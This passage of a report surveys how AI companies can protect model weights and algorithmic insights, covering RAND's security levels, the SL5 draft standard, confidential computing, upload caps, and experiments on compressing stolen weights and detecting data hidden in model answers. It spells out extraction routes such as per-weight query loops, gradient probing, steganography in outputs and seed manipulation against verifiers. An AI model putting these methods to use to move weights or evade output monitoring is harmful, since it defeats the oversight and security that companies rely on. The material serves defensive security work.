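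Some insights are large, which makes them easier to defend, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no sign of a strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Their main example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. Workshop participants said that an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Such ideas lack what the report calls a natural "size defense".

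This finding rests on examples and testimony rather than a survey of insights. It also relies on hindsight. Researchers now know that the attention mechanism was important, but a spy who heard about it alongside a hundred other ideas might not have known which one to pursue. A company's knowledge of which ideas failed is valuable for the same reason. Still, one knowledgeable employee could tell a spy which ideas worked, so this uncertainty offers only modest protection.

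The report uses four properties to describe how exposed an insight is:

- **Complexity and size:** how much information a thief has to obtain
- **Access:** how many people need the insight for their work
- **Medium and location:** whether it exists in code, documents, slides or people's heads
- **Observability:** how much outsiders can infer from the finished product

Two further properties, how widely an insight applies and how long it stays useful, affect its value rather than its security. The table compares a simple rule, a large training system and a set of weights on the first four properties.

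| Property | The Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter | A custom training system of 50,000 lines | A one-terabyte weights file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complexity and size | One sentence, about 50 bytes | About 2 megabytes | 1 terabyte |
| Access | Everyone who plans a large training run | Engineers who build and maintain it | Few people, if staff use the model through restricted software |
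| Medium and location | Heads, slides, messages and planning documents | Code repositories, laptops and documents, with the main ideas also in heads | Servers, if the company follows SL2 |
| Observability | High, if the company publishes the model's size and amount of training data | Probably low, apart from hints in speed and cost | Each answer carries a little information about the weights |

DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule, but suppose it had kept the rule secret and a researcher had mentioned it to a friend at a rival company. No file would have moved, so the leak would not have appeared in network logs. A nondisclosure agreement might have deterred the researcher, but it wouldn't have helped DeepMind detect the conversation. The friend's employer could have applied the rule to its next training run without copying any code. DeepMind's best defence would have been to tell fewer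 people about the rule.

The training system is harder to steal. Reading 2 megabytes aloud would take about 74 half-hour calls, so a thief would realistically have to copy the files. The company can log access to them, ban USB drives and run software that looks for sensitive files leaving the network. But the whole program fits in an email attachment, and a data cap low enough to stop it would make ordinary work impossible. A skilled thief may not need all the code, because the method is usually also recorded in documents and remembered by its developers, and a good description might be enough to rebuild the most valuable parts. Size therefore protects even a large insight far less than it protects weights.

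### What the higher levels would demand of researchers

Both scales use the same grades of attacker, so a reader can compare their demands level by level. The table lists the main effects on staff, taken from the summaries by RAND and by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

| Level | What protecting insights adds | What protecting weights involves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Codenamed compartments with their own nondisclosure agreements, company devices only, no USB drives, random checks on staff | Restricted software for reaching the weights, approval by several people for sensitive actions, an insider-threat programme |
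| 4 | Limits on foreign travel, disclosure of risky relationships, review of publications, remote work only from approved sites, searches on leaving secure areas | Isolated storage, no personal devices near the machines, occasional integrity tests of employees |
| 5 | Work only in isolated, hardened buildings, government clearance or similar vetting, further travel limits, possibly living on site | Supervision of everyone with physical access, a completely isolated network for weights outside production, protection of key staff |

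The biggest difference is compartments, which divide know-how into separate areas so that one spy or stolen password exposes only part of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary data researcher, Dr. Chen, who wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on the mix of training data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, the recipe's team leader sends her a summary. At ISL3, someone cleared for the recipe prepares a version without the sensitive details and sends it through a monitored channel.

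At ISL4, two people have to approve the transfer, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and a hidden marker identifies Dr. Chen's copy if it leaks. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers in another building write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a physical storage device. A spy who recruited Dr. Chen would learn little beyond her own area.

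Protecting algorithmic insights makes it harder for researchers to combine ideas from different areas, which is often how they make progress. Protecting weights causes less of this problem, because colleagues can discuss and use a model without having a copy. At the highest level of security, weights also require isolation and close supervision, but most of these restrictions apply to particular machines and rooms, while those for insights extend to researchers' conversations, travel and relationships.

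The framework's design somewhat exaggerates the contrast between protecting weights and protecting algorithmic insights. Each security level for insights (ISL) includes the measures for weights at the same level and adds more, so protecting insights can't take less work than protecting weights at that level. However, companies can choose a different level for each. The report gives the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights but only ISL2 for its insights.

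Experts disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worthwhile. Some with backgrounds in conventional cybersecurity questioned the need for soundproofing and shielded buildings, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential for defending against states. Supporters and critics of measures that would slow research largely agreed about the security need and the disruption, but disagreed about whether a given company's insights were valuable enough to justify that disruption.

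### Which theft would do more damage

That weights are easier to protect does not make them more worth protecting. A simple way to compare two uses of a security budget is:

net benefit = reduction in the chance of theft × damage from theft − cost

Suppose a company could spend the same amount of money to reduce either the chance of losing its weights by 40 percentage points or the chance of losing its main insights by 10. It should spend the money on the insights only if losing them would do more than four times as much damage as losing the weights. Neither RAND study estimates these numbers, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explicitly decline to quantify the harm from particular thefts.

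The damage also depends on who the thief is. A terrorist group that could never train a model has far more use for weights than for an algorithmic insight, while a state or large company with its own chips and engineers may gain more from the insight. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's preferences between answers to make a model more helpful. Somebody who stole this technique before it was published could have used it to improve every model they trained afterwards, though the theft would not have given them a model. A thief without the resources to use an insight could still sell it to someone who has them.

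What a thief could learn from the weights about how the model was made is mostly its architecture, such as the number of layers. The file is less likely to reveal how the developer cleaned its data or which experiments failed. Protecting the weights therefore also protects some of the developer's know-how. But if a well-funded rival already has the rest of that know-how, it can train a similar model itself, and the only effect of securing the weights is that the rival has to pay for the training run.

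In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought the loss of algorithms was a more urgent problem than the loss of weights. He was concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work, and with competition between the United States and China. He argued that stealing GPT-4 would do little for China without the methods behind it, and that the model would soon be out of date. But he believed American labs were already developing the methods that would lead to AGI, so they would need very strong security for algorithms years before they needed it for weights.

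He estimated that better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for a given result roughly threefold each year, so a two-year lead in algorithms would be worth about ten times as much computing power. By comparison, he thought American export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. He predicted that, without better security, American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

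Aschenbrenner nevertheless considered algorithms defensible. He pointed to trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an employee could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. The comparison is encouraging, but it rests on what people told him, and he was less likely to hear about firms that had lost their advantage. Trading firms also mostly need to keep secrets from competitors, while Aschenbrenner believed that AI companies would need government help against a determined state.

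The 2026 RAND study supports much of his argument about value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report a similar pace of algorithmic progress, and they consider some insights more strategically valuable in some respects than any single model. But they don't say which asset companies should protect first, and they stress that an insight loses its value once others discover it independently.

They cite DeepSeek as an example of what algorithms can do. Its V3 and R1 models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. It also casts some doubt on his expectation that secrecy would keep American labs years ahead, because a capable rival can develop good methods of its own.

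His prediction about leaks is hard to check, even though the 24 months ended in mid-2026. An idea can leak without anyone taking a file, and a rival that uses it may have discovered it independently. Prosecutions for stolen know-how include only the cases that someone detected.

Aschenbrenner also expected the priorities to change. He most feared that China would steal the weights of a model that could do AI research by itself, since it could immediately use the model to improve its own algorithms. His case for protecting algorithms first therefore weakens as AI companies get closer to building such a model.

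## How storage and access are hardened: the published specifications

Published specifications describe in some detail how a company should store its weights and control who can use them. The fullest public list is still the appendix to RAND's 2024 report, which gives measures for all five security levels (SL1 to SL5), with each level including everything from the levels below it. In 2026, RAND published a more formal framework for SL3, and an industry task force published a first draft of a standard for SL5.

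An AI company stores the weights, moves them between machines, loads them to answer customers, lets researchers study them and sometimes copies them to a new site. Each of these stages gives a thief a different way to steal the weights.

### Storing the file

At SL1, the company encrypts the weights with a key of at least 128 bits, and at SL2 with a key of at least 256 bits. An attacker who tried a billion billion keys a second would already need about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key, so thieves try to steal the key instead. The more important change at SL2 is therefore that the company keeps all its keys in a key management system, which releases them only to users who prove their identity, so someone who steals a disk from the data centre gets only encrypted data.

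A thief who logs in as an authorised employee can get past encryption. At SL2, staff therefore confirm sensitive actions with a physical security key, such as a small USB device, either every time or whenever a minute or so has passed since the last check, so a stolen password alone is not enough. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a general guide to AI security, similarly recommends secure servers, encryption in storage and in transit, and role-based access.

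SL2 still allows researchers to copy the weights to other servers, as long as the company blocks or regularly searches for copies that break its rules. At SL3, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places and employees can't make extra copies. The company doesn't run less secure software on the machines that hold the weights or their keys, or share those machines with other organisations, as cloud customers commonly do. Otherwise an attacker could break into a badly protected program and reach the weights from there. Central storage also makes other measures possible, since a company can only monitor copies it knows about.

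Physical security has to stop thieves from leaving with a drive. At SL3, anyone going from a public area to the machines has to pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards check the premises for intruders about once an hour, and staff search for hidden devices about once a month. At SL4, nobody may bring a phone, laptop or USB stick near the machines, and one or two people cannot get in without further approval. Staff also remove or disable speakers, wireless parts and unused ports.

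RAND also suggests decoys at SL3. For example, the company could leave a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has reason to use, and set an alarm to go off if anyone opens the copy. Many experts think decoys are ineffective. They seem most useful against outsiders who are still exploring the network, because an insider who knows where the real weights are can ignore the fake ones.

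### Moving and copying the weights

From SL2 onwards, weights must be encrypted whenever they travel over a public network. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also calls for traffic between buildings to pass through at least two encryption devices in sequence, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

Thiergart and colleagues add further protection for the weights themselves by putting them in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that each sit inside a single building, with no direct network connection between enclaves in different buildings. A hardware limit keeps the flow of data out of each enclave too low to carry the weights, so staff have to copy a model to a new site on encrypted physical media. A thief who intercepted the delivery would still need the key. At least two people have to authorise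 operations on the weights.

This makes it hard to train one model at several sites, because the sites normally exchange corrections to the weights over a network. A full set of corrections has one number per weight, so for a 500-billion-parameter model at 16 bits it takes up another terabyte. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that staff could carry the corrections between sites once a day, but concede that training across sites may not be feasible under their rules.

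### Using weights without reading them

From SL3 onwards, even authorised staff can't open the weights file directly and must use software that makes copying difficult. The most restricted version of this software, which customers also use, accepts text and returns the model's output tokens or the numerical scores behind them.

Banning programs that copy the whole file isn't enough. Suppose an engineer writes a function that takes a number *i* and returns weight number *i*. Each call reveals only 2 bytes and looks harmless, but a loop making a million calls a second would return all 500 billion weights of a one-terabyte model in under six days.

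RAND gives a less obvious example: a program that runs the model with any loss function the engineer supplies and returns the result. A loss function scores how badly a model has done, and training adjusts the weights to lower that score. Loss functions often include a term calculated from the weights themselves. If the program allows this, an engineer could write a "loss" that equals one weight, have the program return it, and do the same for every other weight.

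Researchers who fine-tune a model, meaning train it further, need more than text. RAND proposes two functions for them. One runs a forward pass, in which the researcher sends in lists of numbers that represent the input and gets back the numbers from the model's final layer. The other runs a backward pass. The researcher sends in the gradient at the final layer, which describes how the error would change with each output number, and gets back the gradient at the input. For a single layer with a table of weights *W*, the two calculations are:

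forward: y = Wx

backward: gradient at x = Wᵀ × gradient at y

The researcher sees *x*, *y* and the gradients, while the server keeps *W* and can adjust it. This still leaks information about *W*. If *x* is 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, the forward pass returns the first column of *W*. For a layer of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, 10,000 such inputs, each with the 1 in a different position, would reveal all 100 million weights. A real model has many layers with other operations in between, which defeats this simple version of the attack, but RAND lists extraction through gradients and results as an unsolved design problem and limits these functions to trusted researchers.

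Some research needs more freedom. One option is to let researchers run any code under a cap on total output. The other is an isolated room where engineers can read the weights freely on machines with no outside connection, but can't bring electronic storage in or out. The room relies on the size of the file, on the assumption that people can't carry much out in their heads or on paper, so it would do little to protect an algorithmic insight.

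| Kind of access at SL3 | Who gets it | What a thief could still try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text in, tokens out | Customers and staff | Training an imitation on the answers |
| Forward and backward passes | Trusted researchers | Choosing inputs that reveal the weights |
| Any code, with capped output | At most 100 people | Sending out pieces of the weights within the cap |
| Isolated room | At most 50 people | Smuggling in a storage device |
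| Making authorised copies | At most 20 people | Diverting a copy |

RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20 people look like rules of thumb. The first is twice the 50 accounts that RAND gives elsewhere as an example for researchers with output quotas. The order makes sense, though, because RAND allows the fewest people to have the permissions that would make theft easiest. These permissions expire unless the company renews them, and no outside service gets access to the weights.

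### Approvals, delays and logs

Most of these restrictions depend on software, so an attacker may try to change it. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and the system can't include an override to skip this step. Security staff also review sensitive actions before they take effect, which RAND acknowledges may cause significant delays.

Requiring two approvals stops a single dishonest engineer, but not an attacker who controls several employees' computers and can propose a change from one and approve it from another overnight. At SL4, a change to the code that controls access to the weights therefore has to wait, for example for at least 24 hours, so that other employees have a chance to notice and block it. This may also delay urgent repairs.

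Logs help the company find out what an intruder did. At SL2, the company records all sensitive actions in a system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits to old ones. SL4 adds hardware protection, such as a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction, to pass the records to a separate network. An attacker who later takes over the main system can't erase them.

The company also has to review its logs. At SL3, automated monitoring checks for possible signs of theft, such as a jump in outgoing data, unusually long connections or large amounts of output that people can't read. At SL4, staff instead define the small set of communications they understand, and anything else raises an alarm. The company also runs a program inside the protected area that keeps trying to contact the internet. If it succeeds, the security team has found a gap, possibly before a thief does.

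### Sealing the weights while the model runs

Confidential computing runs the model in a sealed part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues want for SL5, each AI chip has its own, and does the following:

1. When the chip starts, it checks that its built-in software carries the manufacturer's signature, and it records what it has loaded.
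2. It signs this record with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. The system that supplies the weights checks the signature and the record before sending anything. This check is called remote attestation.
3. The weights arrive in encrypted form. The chip blocks the rest of the server from the relevant memory, and only then decrypts them.
4. The chip runs the model using only code that the company has approved and signed.
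5. The chip encrypts its data again before the rest of the server can touch that memory.

An intruder on the server can switch the chip off or feed it prompts, but sees only encrypted weights going in.

RAND sets three conditions for using this technology at SL4. First, the sealed environment must withstand physical attacks, because a thief inside the data centre may be able to tap or open the hardware. Second, the key that protects the weights must be generated inside the sealed environment and exist nowhere else, because a thief who stole a spare key could decrypt a copy of the weights. Third, the environment may run only code that the company has specified in advance, audited and signed, and that code may output nothing but the model's response. Otherwise, an attacker could load a program that prints the weights.

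Commercial chips don't yet meet all of this. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues report that manufacturers still exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to withstand, and researchers have already used such attacks to break some commercial systems. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the memory protection and the checks on code also depend on the server's main processor, so an attacker who defeats that processor's protections may defeat the chip's too.

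Even when code must be signed, an attacker may be able to extract the weights by chaining together small operations that the company has approved individually. This weakness resembles that of the function that returns one weight at a time. Thiergart and colleagues see two promising solutions. The chip could check that operations run in an approved order, or the company could merge many operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination leaks anything. The second option doesn't need help from chip manufacturers but may be harder for the company to implement.

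For SL5, RAND gives two ways to store the weights. The first is a completely isolated network, which it expects companies to use for training and for some or all of their research. The second is a tamperproof device that can run and fine-tune a model but has no function for outputting its weights. RAND expects companies to use this device for every copy of a model that answers customers or staff. It considers the device far more robust than its other proposals, partly because nobody at the company could read the weights inside it, even with everyone's approval. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device. A large model has to be spread over many chips, so the devices would also need to exchange data very quickly without creating a new way to extract the weights.

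A sealed chip may still reveal information through side channels, which are unintended signals such as timing, power use or radio emissions. At SL5, RAND wants calculations to take the same time whatever the values of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues add metal-shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion.

### Why RAND wants two, four and eight layers

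Even a well-designed defence can fail because of a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know of or hasn't yet fixed. RAND therefore recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would still hold if every other layer failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and the company treats the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system's security.

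The benefit depends heavily on whether the layers really are independent. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting through any one layer. With *n* independent layers, the chance of getting through them all is 0.2ⁿ. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that a single weakness, such as a corrupt administrator or a flaw in a chip that several layers use, defeats everything at once. The chance of theft becomes:

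0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2ⁿ

| Level | Layers | Chance of theft if fully independent | Chance of theft with a 1% shared weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL3 | 2 | 4% | 5% |
| SL4 | 4 | 0.16% | 1.2% |
| SL5 | 8 | 0.0003% | 1.0% |

These percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for other values. Once a shared weakness becomes the main danger, adding more layers hardly helps, and the company should look for the weakness. RAND raises the number of layers because stronger attackers have more zero-days and other surprises. The doubling at each level seems to be a judgement rather than a calculation.

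A data cap and confidential computing work well together because the cap depends on a device on the cable, while confidential computing depends on the AI chip. An attacker who breaks the chip's protections still has to get a huge file past the cap. But the cap doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. RAND similarly says that spending more on defences against hacking doesn't make up for weak defences against spies or burglars.

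### RAND's 2026 framework for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) contains 262 controls, or individual security requirements, which RAND adapted from SP 800-53, a general catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The controls are meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, and they address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. A company can introduce them gradually, and RAND designed them to take six to 12 months to implement.

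Adapting an existing catalogue helps because many security teams already know SP 800-53, and a numbered requirement is easier to check than general advice. NIST is still developing its own controls for AI systems, including model weights, with one set for AI developers. It renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS)* in October 2026, after an executive order told US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

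The 2024 description of SL3 called for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger. A company of 3,000 would need 150 people, and hiring them could easily take much of a year, so hiring should probably start first. Staff with access to the weights would go through extensive screening every six months. The company would also have to rebuild research tools that currently read the weights directly. For researchers, the main drawback is probably slower and less flexible experiments, because they could no longer copy a model to another server and try something.

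The timetable is a design goal, and how quickly a company meets it will depend on the security it already has. RAND (2024) had already recommended a shorter list of priorities, including central storage, fewer authorised people, hardened interfaces and confidential computing. It judged that companies could do all of this within a year, and said none of it was yet widely used.

### The task force's draft for SL5

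The Security Level 5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 of its standard, from March 2026, has 43 controls in 10 families, also based on SP 800-53. That is far fewer than RAND's 262 for SL3 because the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. A company would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

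Physical security has to be planned early because it would be difficult to add to a finished data centre. The draft borrows from US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence and calls for a continuous barrier of walls, floor and ceiling, protection against eavesdropping, radio shielding and normally no windows. Chips also take years, because manufacturers have to include the security features before they finalise a design. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want AI companies to negotiate with manufacturers while the chips are still being planned. Vetting staff and checking suppliers takes time too.

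Inside a weight enclave, researchers couldn't type a line of code, look at the result and try another. They would have to submit a program and wait for it to be tested and signed, and they would receive only results that fit within the data limit. Outside the enclaves, on a wider isolated network, they could run unreviewed experiments on confined machines. But that network has no internet connection, and every room with access to it is a secure area without wireless devices or video calls. Only people with the highest internal clearance could enter without an escort, and even they couldn't enter alone.

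This design explicitly relies on the weights being large. Thiergart and colleagues describe the hardware limit on outgoing data as the hard cap that still works if monitoring and other defences fail. They state that this limit assumes the models are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and that a company for which this isn't true will need other controls. They don't give a figure for the limit. The cap doesn't protect research code and algorithmic ideas in the same way. The standard covers them too, but researchers work with them on the wider network, where secrecy depends more on isolation, vetting and the people themselves.

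The design also avoids the hardest problem, serving the public, because its network has no publicly accessible parts. It is mainly for a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself, which makes the model worth more inside the company than as a product. A company that wanted to sell access to the same model would need a different design.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a partial specification for SL5. It describes data centres that only run trained models, with strictly separated systems, data diodes and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, but now says companies could build these centres with proven technology. The new proposal achieves this partly by giving up flexibility, with limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends the centres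 for national security, emergency services and pilot projects rather than general use. It wants detailed design and prototyping to start now.

None of these documents proves that the measures work. RAND described its 2024 levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and a company could adopt every measure but implement one incorrectly. Tests by hired attackers provide better evidence. RAND wants them from SL2 onwards, and at SL3 the testers get the system's code and an employee's login. A successful attack reveals a hole in the defences, but a failed one is weaker evidence that they would hold, particularly against states, since no hired team has a thousand people and a billion dollars.

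People who would have to carry out the SL5 draft contributed to it, including senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, though this doesn't imply that they endorse all of it. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by a leading state, or that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Under the draft, a company's own security chief also certifies its buildings, and the task force asks whether that provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

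## Experiments on compressing weights and detecting their removal

An upload limit delays a thief in proportion to the amount of data they have to send. Compressing the weights shortens the delay, but a defender can lengthen it by making stolen data harder to hide in the model's answers. Researchers have tested both methods, mostly on small models whose weights anyone can download.

### How far a thief can compress the weights

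A company that runs a compressed model has to unpack the weights quickly, because its chips use them again for every token. Standard compression methods preserve quality well only down to about 4 bits per weight. A thief has to unpack the weights only once, so they can do it slowly on their own machines and then use further training to repair the quality lost to compression. The repaired model doesn't have to stay small.

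Brown and colleagues measured how much this freedom helps. They divided the weights into small groups, replaced each group with the nearest pattern from a limited set, rebuilt the model from those patterns, and then trained it on public data. They tested two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and measured compression relative to 16 bits per weight. One measure of quality was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

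The last column of the table applies each level of compression to a one-terabyte model under RAND's example SL4 cap of 5% of the file a year.

| Model tested | Bits per weight | Times smaller | MMLU score | Time to remove a 1 TB model compressed this far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5% | 20 years |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5% | 2.5 years |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9% | 17 months |
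| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4% | 9 months |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5% | 20 years |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5% | 3.8 years |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2% | 2.8 years |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5% | 23 months |

The study's claim of 16-fold compression is based on the 1.15-bit copy of the smaller model, which is actually 14 times smaller than the original. The copy lost only 1.6 points on the exam, but its predictions of ordinary web text worsened more. Its average log loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so it typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original did.

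The larger model did worse, scoring below the uncompressed small model at 1.5 bits, so a thief would have been better off downloading the small one. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Brown and colleagues repaired the larger model with only 50 million tokens of training, compared with 1 billion for the smaller. At 2 to 3 bits, the larger model scored about the same with AQLM, a leading method for compressing models that still have to run fast, as with the thief's method. Not needing the model to run fast helped the thief most at smaller sizes. At 1.15 bits, AQLM's copy of the small model did no better than guessing.

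The repair took only a billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of the data that Alibaba used to train Qwen2. A model that started from random weights and got the same training did no better than chance, so the repaired model's abilities came from the compressed weights. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a 500-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would occupy a hundred H100 chips for about a day. Nobody knows whether a billion tokens would be enough to repair a model that size.

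The claim of 100-fold compression has much weaker support. It comes from compressing Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. The average squared error in the rebuilt weights stayed low even at 0.1 bits per weight, which is 160-fold compression, but Brown and colleagues did not test what the rebuilt model could do. An earlier workshop paper by Brown and Mazeika, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, claimed up to 16-fold compression.

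Information theory gives a reason for doubt. If the weights were independent random numbers from a bell curve, no method could get the squared error below this share of their variance:

smallest possible error = 2^(−2 × bits per weight)

If weights were independent and normally distributed, compressing them to 1.15 bits each would leave a mean squared error of at least 20% of their variance. At 0.1 bits the minimum is 87%, so the copy would have lost almost everything. Real weights have some structure that a thief can exploit, but compressing them to 0.1 bits each would require a great deal of it. A low absolute error may also just mean that the weights are small numbers.

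### What this does to a yearly cap

If the study's headline figures are right, stealing a one-terabyte model under the SL4 cap would take 15 months at 16-fold compression and about 10 weeks at 100-fold, compared with 20 years uncompressed. RAND advises planning for a thief who needs only a tenth of the file, which would take two years to steal. Compression of 16-fold is therefore a little worse than RAND's margin allows for, while 100-fold would make the cap nearly useless against a patient attacker.

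These comparisons work only if every figure starts from the same precision. A 4-bit copy is already a quarter of the 16-bit size, so reducing it to 1 bit makes it only four times smaller. If the company itself stores the model at 4 bits, its file is 250 gigabytes and a 5% cap allows only 12.5 gigabytes a year. Removing a 1-bit copy would then take five years instead of 15 months, although the company would have to fit its customers' answers into a quarter of the space.

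### Defences built into the weights

Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of protecting the weights themselves. Compression exploits similarities, so they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a penalty that made the rows of its weights less alike. This made compression only 3 to 10% harder, which would extend 15 months to 16.5 at best.

Another defence changes the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers. In a chain of two multiplications, for example, doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the result the same. A thief who removes the weights gradually would collect pieces of different versions that don't fit together. But the researchers found that a standard matrix calculation undoes much of the change. After a few dozen steps of training, they could use one recovered layer inside a smaller model. Rebuilding the whole model this way proved much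 harder, so the defence may still have some value.

*Unextractable Protocol Models*, by Long and colleagues, reports a better result for models that many participants train and run together. Changing the weights every 30 seconds slowed answers by 3%, and repairing a model assembled from mismatched pieces took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train one from scratch. An intruder in a company's data centre may have an easier task, because if they can save one complete version on a hacked machine, they can send it out slowly and ignore later changes.

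Brown and colleagues prefer a forensic watermark, a faint pattern in the weights that records when and where the company used that copy. Adding the 128-bit message to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it without error after further training on 1.2 million tokens. That is about 1/800 of the training it took to repair the compressed 1.5B model, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. A watermark doesn't delay a theft. It can help the owner prove that a model is stolen and trace the leak, but only if the owner can examine the weights. A state that runs the model in secret is unlikely to allow that.

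### Making honest answers smaller

Defenders can use compression too, because a company that compresses its answers can set a lower cap. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested Greenblatt's proposal to use a weaker model's predictions to help compress a stronger model's text. Real chatbot answers shrank to 18% of their original size, or 9% with add-ons trained on particular topics. That is roughly 1.4 bits per token, far above the 0.1 Greenblatt hoped for. Asking the model to rewrite its answers to maths problems as briefly as possible shrank them to 3–4%, but customers would then receive the shorter text.

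In a more extreme scheme, the strong model sends out only ten yes-or-no answers. A small model outside attempts the problem, generates ten questions about its solution and then revises it. Depending on the test, this fixed between 7% and 72% of the problems that the small model had got wrong but a stronger one could solve. However, the small model often did about as well when it answered its own questions. The strong model also had access to the correct solution, which it wouldn't have in normal use.

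*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post about this work, converts the results into theft times for a one-terabyte model whose service sends out a terabyte of text a day. If outgoing data were capped at just what the service needs, stealing the weights would take one day without text compression, 5 to 10 days with exact compression, and 10 to 20 days with rewriting. A thief who could shrink the weights 14-fold would more than cancel a tenfold gain from compressing the text, because a 72-gigabyte copy would get out in 17 hours under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day.

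A commenter on the post pointed out that a thief who used the whole allowance would leave every customer without an answer, and somebody would notice. To avoid notice, the thief has to hide the weights in answers that still look normal.

### Screening answers for unlikely wording

In 2024 Adam Karvonen proposed screening all outgoing text with a small language model, in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

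perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ p)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token. Weights written out as text would look like gibberish and score very high. The filter wouldn't need to be accurate. Even if the company let through 100 megabytes of suspicious text a day, a two-terabyte model would take 20,000 days to leave.

Karvonen said that he had not run experiments to test this idea. A commenter objected that a thief can hide data in natural text by choosing between equally good words, and suggested instead compressing predictable text and putting a hard limit on the compressed size. Karvonen replied that a filter would still reduce the amount of data a thief could fit into each message. The 2025 paper by Rinberg and colleagues, which Karvonen co-wrote, later described such filters as an inexpensive first defence that a capable thief could easily evade.

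### Recomputing answers to find hidden data

Rinberg and colleagues instead propose checking whether the model would have written a given answer. For each token, a language model calculates the probabilities of the candidates and uses a random number to pick one. The computer generates these random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the process. The company logs all three along with the answer, and a separate verification server recalculates a random sample of the answers.

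About 98% of tokens come out the same. The others may differ because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and this can tip the balance between two almost equally good tokens. A thief who wants to stay undetected can hide data only in this remaining uncertainty. If the verifier would accept any of *n* tokens at some position, the thief's choice there can carry at most log₂ *n* bits, so:

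hidden bits in an answer ≤ sum of log₂ *n* over all its tokens

Where only one token is acceptable, the thief can hide nothing, because log₂ 1 = 0. If 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, the thief can hide at most 0.02 bits per token on average, whatever encoding they use.

Rinberg and colleagues measured this on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum. The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 0.01% of honest tokens, while the abstract gives 10⁻², or 1%. Even at 0.01%, a 500-token answer would have about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm.

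For a one-terabyte model and a terabyte of traffic a day, they calculate that checking would lengthen the theft from one day to more than 200. The one-day figure assumes that the thief fills every token with about 16 bits of stolen data, which would produce gibberish. Brown and colleagues assume that a careful thief hides 5 bits per English word, or just under 4 per token. Measured against that slower rate, checking slows the theft by a factor closer to 50 than 200.

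Checking an answer is typically three to ten times as fast as writing it, because the verifier can process all the tokens at once. The verifier also needs to check only a sample of answers. If 1% of answers contained hidden data, 460 random checks would have a 99% chance of including at least one of those answers.

Unlike an upload limit, the method depends on an intruder being unable to tamper with the logs or the verification server, predict which answers the server will check, or control the seeds. An intruder who controlled the seeds could try one after another until the model's unaltered output happened to encode the stolen data.

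### Tests against simulated thieves

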